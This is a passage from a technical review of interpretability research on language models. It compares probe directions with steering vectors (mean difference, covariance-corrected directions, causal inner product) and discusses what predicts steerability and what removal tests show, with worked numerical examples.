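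For example, suppose the reading direction for "female" is (1, 0) and the one for "French" is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the context vector raises the "female" score by 1 but also raises the "French" score by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) raises the "female" score by 0.8 and leaves the "French" score unchanged. The best steering vector therefore depends on how the model reads other concepts, which we can't learn from a probe's accuracy.

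The angles in this example are partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $A$, we could replace every $g(y)$ with $A\,g(y)$ and every $f(x)$ with $A^{-T}f(x)$. This would preserve all the dot products, and so the model's predictions, but it could change the angle between a reading direction and a steering vector. A small cosine between the two is therefore weak evidence that they relate to different concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

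Park and colleagues' solution is to measure angles with a matrix $M$, chosen so that $r_W^{T}M\,r_Z = 0$ for all causally separable concepts. They call this a causal inner product and prove that $M$ then converts one kind of direction into the other, $s_W \propto M\,r_W$. Their estimate of $M$ is the inverse covariance of the token vectors, which gives

$$s_W = \mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}\,r_W$$

This conversion serves a similar purpose to the one by Haufe and colleagues, but it uses how the token vectors vary instead of how the activations vary. Both remain valid after the change of coordinates by $A$, but they may give different steering vectors.

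The estimate depends on several assumptions. Park and colleagues treat concepts as binary and assume that the output word reveals a concept's value. They also assume that if a word is drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is independent of its value on a causally separable one. For example, knowing that a random word is French should be little help in predicting whether it refers to a man. The proof requires as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2-7B. Even then, one number per dimension is undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principled reason.

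"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested its theory on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, including verb endings, capitalization and pairs of languages. For all but one, the differences between paired words were much better aligned with the concept's direction than differences between random words. The French–Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male–female direction did not. To test steering, the paper converted the male–female direction from one that reads the concept into one that changes it. The model's most likely word after "Long live the" was originally "king". Adding increasing amounts of the converted vector made "queen" the most likely word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. In the plotted example, the vector did not change the odds of "King" over "king".

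These results show that a converted reading direction can steer the model, but the main experiments don't steer with the unconverted $r_W$, so they don't show whether the conversion was necessary. Park and colleagues also say that they don't address intermediate layers, where most truth probes operate. At those layers, no set of token vectors defines what the rest of the model reads.

### A family of directions between probe and mean difference

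Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested the question in the middle layers. Earlier studies mostly compared a trained probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a whole range of directions between the two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ controls how much of the covariance correction to keep. A very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the discriminant direction if $\Sigma$ has an inverse. Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-coordinate example, $\tau$ is 1 and the family looks like this:

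| $\lambda$ | Direction | AUROC | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| $\tau$ | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| $10\tau$ | (1, −0.08) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| infinite | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 |

In the example we know $\Sigma$ exactly, so we can safely apply the full correction. Sadeghi and Becker had to estimate $\Sigma$ from fewer texts than dimensions, which makes a full correction unreliable.

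The experiments used three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. The truthfulness texts came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with 5,882 true and false answers. The sentiment texts were 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews. Half of each dataset was used to compute the directions and the other half to test them.

To steer the model, they added $w_\lambda$ to the activation at the last prompt token and all later tokens. The truthfulness measure is the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt is the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the measure is the log-odds of eight positive words over eight negative ones.

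A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so a fair comparison has to limit how hard each direction can push. Sadeghi and Becker allowed every direction the same side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They measured it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before steering, $p_0$, and after it, $p_T$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p_0(v)\,\ln\frac{p_0(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

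The limit was the average divergence produced by a moderate push along the mean difference, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A divergence this small means that steering changes the model's predictions only slightly. For example, changing the probabilities of two words from 50% each to 52.5% and 47.5% would produce a divergence of about 0.00125. The limit also avoids a weakness of Marks and Tegmark's interventions, in which the mean-difference vector was longer than the vectors for the other directions.

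In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, with a held-out AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, at $10\tau$ to $316\tau$. The last three columns of the table give the steering effect as a share of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept and model | Best probe's AUROC | Effect at $\tau$ | Effect at $10\tau$ | Effect at $100\tau$ |
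|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 74% | 100% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 80% | 112% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 107% | 103% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 121% | 129% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 142% | 151% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 127% | 116% |

For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, and no direction was clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (99 to 111% of its effect), and directions further along steered better. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best of these on one half of the test data, and it beat the mean difference by 27 to 56% on the other half.

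The absolute effects were modest. In Llama, the mean difference raised the truthfulness margin by 0.33 nats, which multiplies the true answer's likelihood relative to its closest alternative by about 1.4. This may not change which answer the model gives.

In Gemma, the mean difference steered both truthfulness and sentiment even though it separated them poorly, with AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.63. A large part of that vector seems to lie along directions that have little to do with either concept, which would add noise to the probe's score without changing the model's output much.

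A simple model accounts for much of the pattern. Suppose only the part of the push along the mean difference has any effect. If $a_\lambda$ is the strength at which $w_\lambda$ reaches the permitted side effect, and $a_\delta$ the same for the mean difference, the relative effect should be

$$\frac{a_\lambda}{a_\delta}\,\cos(w_\lambda, \delta)$$

The probe directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit allowed pushes along them to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as pushes along the mean difference. If only the part of a push along the mean difference matters, a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as large would give 42% of the mean difference's effect. Across the 14 directions tested, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.91 to 1.00. So for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, later layers responded roughly as if they read the activation along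 the mean difference rather than along the filter that separates the texts best. The predictions were too low for sentiment steering in Llama and Qwen, where some of the push at right angles to the mean difference must also have helped.

### Other texts and other layers

The good results for sentiment probes may come from a mismatch between the probe text and the steering text. The probe used the first 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with the same text for both. Directions closer to the mean difference still steered better in all six combinations. But for sentiment, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 22 to 54% of the mean difference's effect, compared with 76 to 100% before. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from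 56% to 31% in Qwen.

This control has its own complications. The shorter texts made the sentiment probes slightly less accurate, and in Llama the best probe moved from $3\tau$ to $32\tau$, so the 22% figure no longer applies to the best probe there. For truthfulness in Gemma, however, the direction at $\tau$ had 130% of the mean difference's effect, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19 nats.

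Sadeghi and Becker also tested ten depths in each model, which gives 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions were, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all.

The sweep also shows that a concept can stay readable in layers where adding its direction does almost nothing. At layer 10 of Llama, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.946, and adding the mean difference raised the margin by 0.455 nats. At layer 28 of 32, the AUROC was still 0.937, but the effect was only 0.011 nats. In Gemma, the effect fell from 0.561 to 0.046 nats between layers 21 and 27, while the AUROC hardly changed. The effects aren't strictly comparable because the permitted side effect differed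 between layers, but in Llama the limit was loosest at layer 28, so a tighter limit doesn't explain the drop there. One likely reason for the drop is that few layers remain to process a change made so late.

### Carrying directions into another model

If a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, they should also need different treatment when a researcher moves them between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models, using only neutral text. Let $M_{A\to B}$ map activations of model A to those of model B, and $M_{B\to A}$ do the reverse. A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement, so it becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A probe $w$ computes a score, and

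$$w\cdot h_A \approx w\cdot(M_{B\to A}\,h_B) = (M_{B\to A}^{T}\,w)\cdot h_B$$

apart from a constant, so the probe becomes $M_{B\to A}^{T}\,w$.

When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma using the rule for steering vectors, the probes' AUROC above chance was between −10% and 17% of that of Gemma's own probes. With the correct rule for probes, it was 86 to 91%.

Across the twelve combinations of model pair and concept, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the target's steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 cases. Part of that gap comes from the AUROC scale, which is compressed near 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 has a $d'$ of about 2.66. Reducing that $d'$ by a third lowers the AUROC to about 0.89, which keeps 84% of the probe's advantage over chance. Measured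 by $d'$, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79%, a larger share than the mean differences kept in 9 of the 12 cases.

The result suggests that directions for reading a concept correspond more closely across models than directions for changing it, but it isn't strong evidence. The maps were less accurate on the concept texts than on neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors. The twelve cases come from only three models, and nine of them were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance.

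The within-model finding is more reliable, but it also has limits. It covers only models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and single directions computed from a formula rather than trained probes. Marks and Tegmark found that the mean difference's advantage mostly disappeared in their 70-billion-parameter model, and nobody has repeated Sadeghi and Becker's comparison at that size. The side effect was also measured only on the next token of neutral sentences, so two directions with the same measured side effect could still disrupt an actual answer by different amounts.

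### Probe directions that do steer

Some probe directions steer well. One example is the direction for "unknown", a third concept in Sadeghi and Becker's study, which separates questions a model can't answer from those it can. They steered the models towards "unknown" on factual questions and counted how often wrong answers turned into "I don't know". The table covers questions the model got wrong and gave varying answers to when asked repeatedly.

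| Direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | +44 points | +30 | +18 |
| Probe | +32 | +28 | +18 |
| Random | +7 | +9 | +1 |

The probe was clearly weaker only in Llama. Sadeghi and Becker chose its $\lambda$ by cross-validation, and in each model at least one of the two chosen values was $3\tau$, with the other as high as $32\tau$. Some of these probes had therefore already moved much of the way toward the mean difference.

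The same may be true of many trained probes. Researchers often add a penalty on large weights to logistic regression, and as the penalty grows, the fitted direction turns towards the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker mention that Gao and colleagues take steering directions from probes with such a penalty. Two studies that steer "with a probe" may therefore use quite different directions if their penalties differ in size.

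The measured effect of steering also depends on what it is compared with. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a probe to steer an OLMo model towards or away from story events labelled SOCIAL. At strength 16, steering towards these events made their rate 23.7 percentage points higher than steering with a random direction did, and steering away made it 17.8 points lower. At strength 32, the differences were 33.9 and 24.9 points. The random direction lowered the rate by 7 to 8 points compared with no steering, so comparing the probe only with no steering would have given the wrong effect size. But the experiment used only one random direction and didn't test the mean difference. It shows that a probe's direction can steer as intended, but another direction could still steer better with the same level of side effects.

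In other cases, none of the directions tested has worked reliably. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to improve the accuracy of models that apply the same layers repeatedly. It tested seven ways of choosing a direction, including a probe's weights, the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and three trained methods. All of them changed the outputs, but none consistently improved accuracy on new questions. One trained method increased its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, so they could have missed modest gains.

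The problem here may have been the target more than the choice of direction. A probe can detect signs that an answer will be wrong, such as an obscure subject, but adding a vector can't supply a fact the model never learned. Even among wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly in another attempt, Sadeghi and Becker found that steering towards "unknown" corrected 11% in Llama and 3% in each of the other models. Steering in a random direction corrected 6 to 9%.

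## Whether well-separated concepts are easier to steer

Even when researchers steer with the mean difference, the model's behaviour shifts much more for some concepts than for others. Several recent studies find that separation helps predict which concepts are easier to steer. But the measures that predict steering best depend on the size of the mean difference, and a probe can be very accurate even when that difference is small.

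### Behaviours that resist steering

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that steering worked unevenly across behaviours and barely worked at all for some. The variation depended more on the dataset than on the model. They measured it with multiple-choice questions, in which one answer $y^+$ shows the behaviour and the other, $y^-$, doesn't. The model's preference is

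$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

where a logit is a token's score before the softmax. A researcher adds the steering vector multiplied by several different strengths, averages $m$ over the questions at each strength, and fits a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability. If the average preference is −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, steerability is 1.5.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) looked for the causes of unreliable steering in 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. He computed each mean difference from 250 pairs of activations at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering moved the model's preference in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

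Datasets with a higher $d'$ along the mean difference had higher steerability and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Both rank correlations were statistically significant. The two classes hardly overlapped along the mean difference in an easily steered dataset but overlapped heavily in a poorly steered one.

In the poorly steered dataset, the two classes barely overlapped along the discriminant direction or the logistic regression direction. However, Braun fitted these directions to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions and scored them on the same activations, so a linear boundary could have separated the activations perfectly whatever their labels. His results therefore don't show whether the held-out accuracy of the best probe predicts steerability. Across the datasets, $d'$ along the discriminant direction was not significantly correlated with $d'$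 along the mean difference, so one can't substitute for the other.

Having too few examples can explain little of the difference between behaviours. For most datasets, the mean difference computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the one computed from 500. The 150 pairs were among the 500, which inflates the similarity, but after allowing for this, a vector computed from 250 pairs should still have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the one from unlimited data.

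The wording of the training prompts also doesn't explain why some behaviours are harder to steer than others. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt sometimes had a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, but no kind was clearly best, and mostly the same behaviours were hard to steer whichever kind was used.

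The datasets did differ in how well their individual pairs agreed. In the most steerable datasets, the difference within a pair was typically about twice as long as the average difference, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable ones. A single vector is then a poor summary of what changes from one text to the next.

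### Signal-to-noise ratios in six models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested whether separation predicts steerability more widely. They used six instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets cover personality and attitudes (26), safety (7) and kinds of truth (5). They used half of each dataset to compute the mean difference and the separation, and the other half to measure steerability. Their most successful measure was a signal-to-noise ratio,

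$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^+ + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^-}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the variances of all coordinates within a class. Unlike $d'$, this ratio counts the spread in every direction, including directions that a probe could ignore.

Across all models, datasets and layers, the SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so a linear fit on the SNR would account for about 58% of the variance in steerability. The correlation also held within each group of datasets. Depending on the model, it was 0.58 to 0.81 for personality, 0.77 to 0.90 for safety and 0.69 to 0.86 for truth.

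| Measure | Correlation in the six models | Controlling for layer | Controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Average cosine of pairs with the mean difference | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the pair differences | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Some layers might have both a high SNR and high steerability for reasons unrelated to the concept. To control for this, Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted each layer's average from both quantities and correlated what was left. This compares datasets at the same layer, which tests whether well-separated concepts are easier to steer. The rank correlation was 0.72, so a few extreme datasets don't explain the result. Controlling for dataset instead compares layers for the same concept. This lowered the rank correlation to 0.56, so the SNR is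 a less reliable guide to the best layer than to which concepts are easier to steer.

The first two measures in the table are closely related, so their similar scores are not independent evidence. If the activations in a pair vary independently and all the pair differences have about the same length, the average cosine is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}/(1+\mathrm{SNR})}$.

Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that these are correlations and that an unknown third factor could cause both good separation and good steering. They tested only multiple-choice answers, so vectors that score well could still make free-form text less fluent.

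### Longer vectors push harder

One possible common factor is the length of the steering vector. Both studies add the mean difference without rescaling it. If $g$ is the direction in which the preference $m$ rises fastest, then for small pushes

$$\text{steerability} \approx g\cdot\delta = |g|\,|\delta|\cos(g,\delta)$$

Doubling the length of $\delta$ doubles the steerability and, if the spread stays the same, quadruples the SNR. Steerability and SNR could therefore be correlated even if a push of fixed length had the same effect on the model for every concept.

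Bhattarai and Alhanai correlated $|\delta|^2$ alone with steerability on the personality datasets. In the Qwen and Gemma models the correlation was 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.58 to 0.81 for the full ratio, and in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model $|\delta|^2$ had the stronger correlation. But in the two Llama models the correlation was −0.03 and 0.12, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for the full ratio. Length may account for much of the relationship in some models, but it can't account for all of it. Steering with vectors of equal length would be a better test.

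### What the synthetic test explains

Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known concept direction. Each activation combined that direction with 20 to 120 randomly chosen background features. The two classes differed only in the average strength of the concept. The researchers computed the mean difference from 400 pairs and measured its cosine similarity with the true direction.

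Across 6,000 runs, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this cosine. Its correlation was only −0.33 with the number of active background features and −0.01 with the largest overlap between feature directions. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that the SNR predicts steerability because it reflects how well the mean difference recovers the true direction.

A correlation near 0.91 is what we would expect from sampling error. With $n$ independent pairs, the error in the mean difference has an average squared length of $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^+ + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^-)/n$. If $R$ is the SNR that unlimited data would give, then

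$$\cos(\hat{\delta},\delta) \approx \sqrt{\frac{nR}{1+nR}}$$

With $n$ fixed at 400, recovery depends only on $R$. For 20 background features, the formula gives cosines from about 0.2 at the smallest class difference in the experiment to about 0.86 at the largest.

In this experiment, the background features are unrelated to the classes, so only chance can turn the mean difference away from the true direction. In real texts, features that correlate with the concept can do this too. If the kind answers in a dataset are also longer than the unkind ones, the difference in length adds to $\delta$ and can raise the SNR while making the vector a worse estimate of kindness. Sampling error was also small for most of Braun's datasets, but they still differed greatly in steerability. The synthetic test shows why weakly separated concepts need more examples, but it doesn't explain most of the variation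 in his results.

### Reading with the model's own output matrix

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) predicts where steering will work from logit lens accuracy, without measuring the separation between classes. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if it came from the last layer. Its accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct next token gets the highest score.

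He wrote 25 sets of prompts using consistent templates. Each set had two possible answers, such as "Europe" or "Asia" and "metal" or "wood", with about 22 items per answer. For each set, he added the mean difference to prompts with the other answer and measured how much the target token's probability rose. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the highest lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, across 23 or 24 sets.

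Many sets had almost no lens accuracy and almost no steering effect, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the 9 to 14 sets per model with lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was only 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma 2 2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.

Vector length could affect these results too. Billa lists the lengths for eight of the two-answer sets in Gemma. The vector for Europe and Asia was 112.5 long and raised the target's probability by 0.198, while the one for even and odd was 13.9 long and raised it by 0.006. Across the eight sets, the steering effect has a rank correlation of 0.90 with vector length and 0.67 with lens accuracy. Billa chose these sets as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

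Another of his results suggests that lens accuracy reflects more than vector length. He divided each steering effect by the KL divergence it caused on unrelated prompts. For small pushes, this divergence grows with the square of the vector's length, so dividing by it penalizes long vectors. Lens accuracy still had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with this ratio in three models.

Billa also compared the lens with ordinary probes on five broader groups of prompts. In Gemma, logistic regression was more than 93% accurate at every layer in cross-validation. For sequences such as months and weekdays, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best steering layer. The gap was smaller for geography (0.034 against 0.084) and smaller still for arithmetic (0.113 against 0.130).

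Billa attributes the high probe accuracy to the 2,304 dimensions, but high dimension alone can't produce high accuracy on held-out examples. Uneven group sizes may be part of the reason. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the steering target, "November", as their answer. If the probe's task was to pick out these prompts, a probe that always predicted "no" would be 97.7% accurate.

Lens accuracy was zero in the first 16 of Gemma's 26 layers, and steering at the middle layer had almost no effect. Sadeghi and Becker found nearly the opposite for truthfulness in Llama, where steering worked at layer 10 but hardly at all at layer 28. This could be because the two studies steered different things. Steering in a late layer can directly raise the score of a particular token, such as "Paris", but a change in truthfulness may need more layers to affect the answer. Lens accuracy may therefore predict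 how well steering works for single next tokens but not for behaviour in general.

### Equal accuracy with different signal-to-noise ratios

An invented example shows how two concepts can have the same probe accuracy but differ on these predictors. Suppose that activations have 100 high-variance coordinates, each with a within-class variance of 9, and 1,000 low-variance ones, each with a variance of 0.1. The coordinates vary independently within each class, and their variances sum to 1,000. Concept A shifts only the high-variance coordinates, each by 0.9. Concept B shifts each high-variance coordinate by 0.3 and each low-variance one by about 0.028.

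The best probe weights each coordinate by its shift divided by its variance. Its squared $d'$ is the sum of the squared shifts, each divided by the variance:

$$d'^2_A = \frac{100\times 0.9^2}{9} = 9, \qquad d'^2_B = \frac{100\times 0.3^2}{9} + \frac{1{,}000\times 0.0008}{0.1} = 1 + 8 = 9$$

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the best probe | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| AUROC along the mean difference | 0.983 | 0.779 |
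| d' along the mean difference | 3.00 | 1.09 |
| Length of the mean difference | 9.00 | 3.13 |
| SNR | 0.041 | 0.005 |
| Cosine of the best probe with the mean difference | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Cosine of a mean difference from 250 pairs with the true one | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The probe separates the classes of B mostly by adding up weak cues in the quiet coordinates. These cues contribute 8 of the 9 units of $d'^2$ but only 0.8 of the 9.8 units of squared length in the mean difference. The SNR and $d'$ along the mean difference are therefore low for B, although a probe can separate its classes as well as those of A.

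If later layers respond equally to steps of the same length along either mean difference, adding the full mean difference has 2.9 times as much effect for A as for B. For B, a push along the best probe moves the activation only 32% as far along the mean difference as an equally long push along the mean difference itself. So the SNR can predict which concepts steer well even though the best probe for a concept is a poor steering vector, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness.

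The prediction could also fail if the trained weights of later layers respond strongly to the quiet coordinates. B would then be easier to steer than its SNR suggests. None of the separation measures in the table accounts for those weights. The logit lens uses the output matrix, but not the weights of the layers in between.

### Readable correctness that steering did not improve

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* is a possible counterexample. In the study's main model, a probe could partly predict from the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether the answer to a logic question would be right, before the model had stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in those tokens. Some of this signal reflected how hard the question was. But on a second set of questions, when the model gave both a right and a wrong answer to the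 same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time.

Steering still didn't consistently improve the answers, even along the mean difference, but this is weak evidence against a link between separation and steerability. The steering directions came from earlier work, not from the probe with an AUROC of 0.758. Many of the tests used only 6 to 12 tasks, and the steering may have been too weak. At the largest listed strength, a vector of length 1 changed the activation's coordinates by only about 0.0003 (root mean square), and the rescaled probe direction changed them by 0.016. The SNR could also be very low, since we can't infer it from the probe's AUROC.

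The probe may also have partly detected that the model was about to answer too soon, rather than the quality of its reasoning. It ranked pairs correctly 76% of the time when the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one, but only 52% of the time in the other pairs. If so, steering against that tendency could delay the answer without supplying the missing step in the argument.

### Removing what a probe reads

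Steering tests the effect of adding a direction to a model's activations, while removing information tests whether the model relies on it. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced a removal test called amnesic probing. They removed linguistic properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and measured how much its predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much BERT relied on that property.

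The two invented concepts, A and B, help explain why. By the LEACE theorem, removing the mean difference makes both concepts unreadable to a logistic regression probe. But the effect of removing it on the model's output depends on how much the activations vary along that direction and how strongly later layers respond to it, and a probe's accuracy doesn't measure either of these.

Removing a direction also removes whatever else varies along it. With classes of equal size, the concept contributes $|\delta|^2/4$ to the variance along its mean difference. For A, this is 20.25 out of a total of 29.25, or 69%. For B, it is 2.45 out of 10.72, or 23%. The other 77% of the variance removed for B is variation within the classes, so if the model's predictions got worse, the loss of the concept might not be the reason. Removing a random direction is a weak control, because that direction may have much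 less variance. A better control would remove an unrelated direction with the same variance.

The replacement value can matter as much as the direction. If Delisle and Tan had only tried replacing PC1 with its overall average, and not also with its average at each token position, their results would have suggested that Llama needs the differences between texts along PC1.

A removal test can also miss a concept that the model uses. Later layers may recover the concept from other tokens the researcher left unchanged, or from a nonlinear trace at the same token. An unchanged output therefore shows only that the model did not need that direction at that layer and token.
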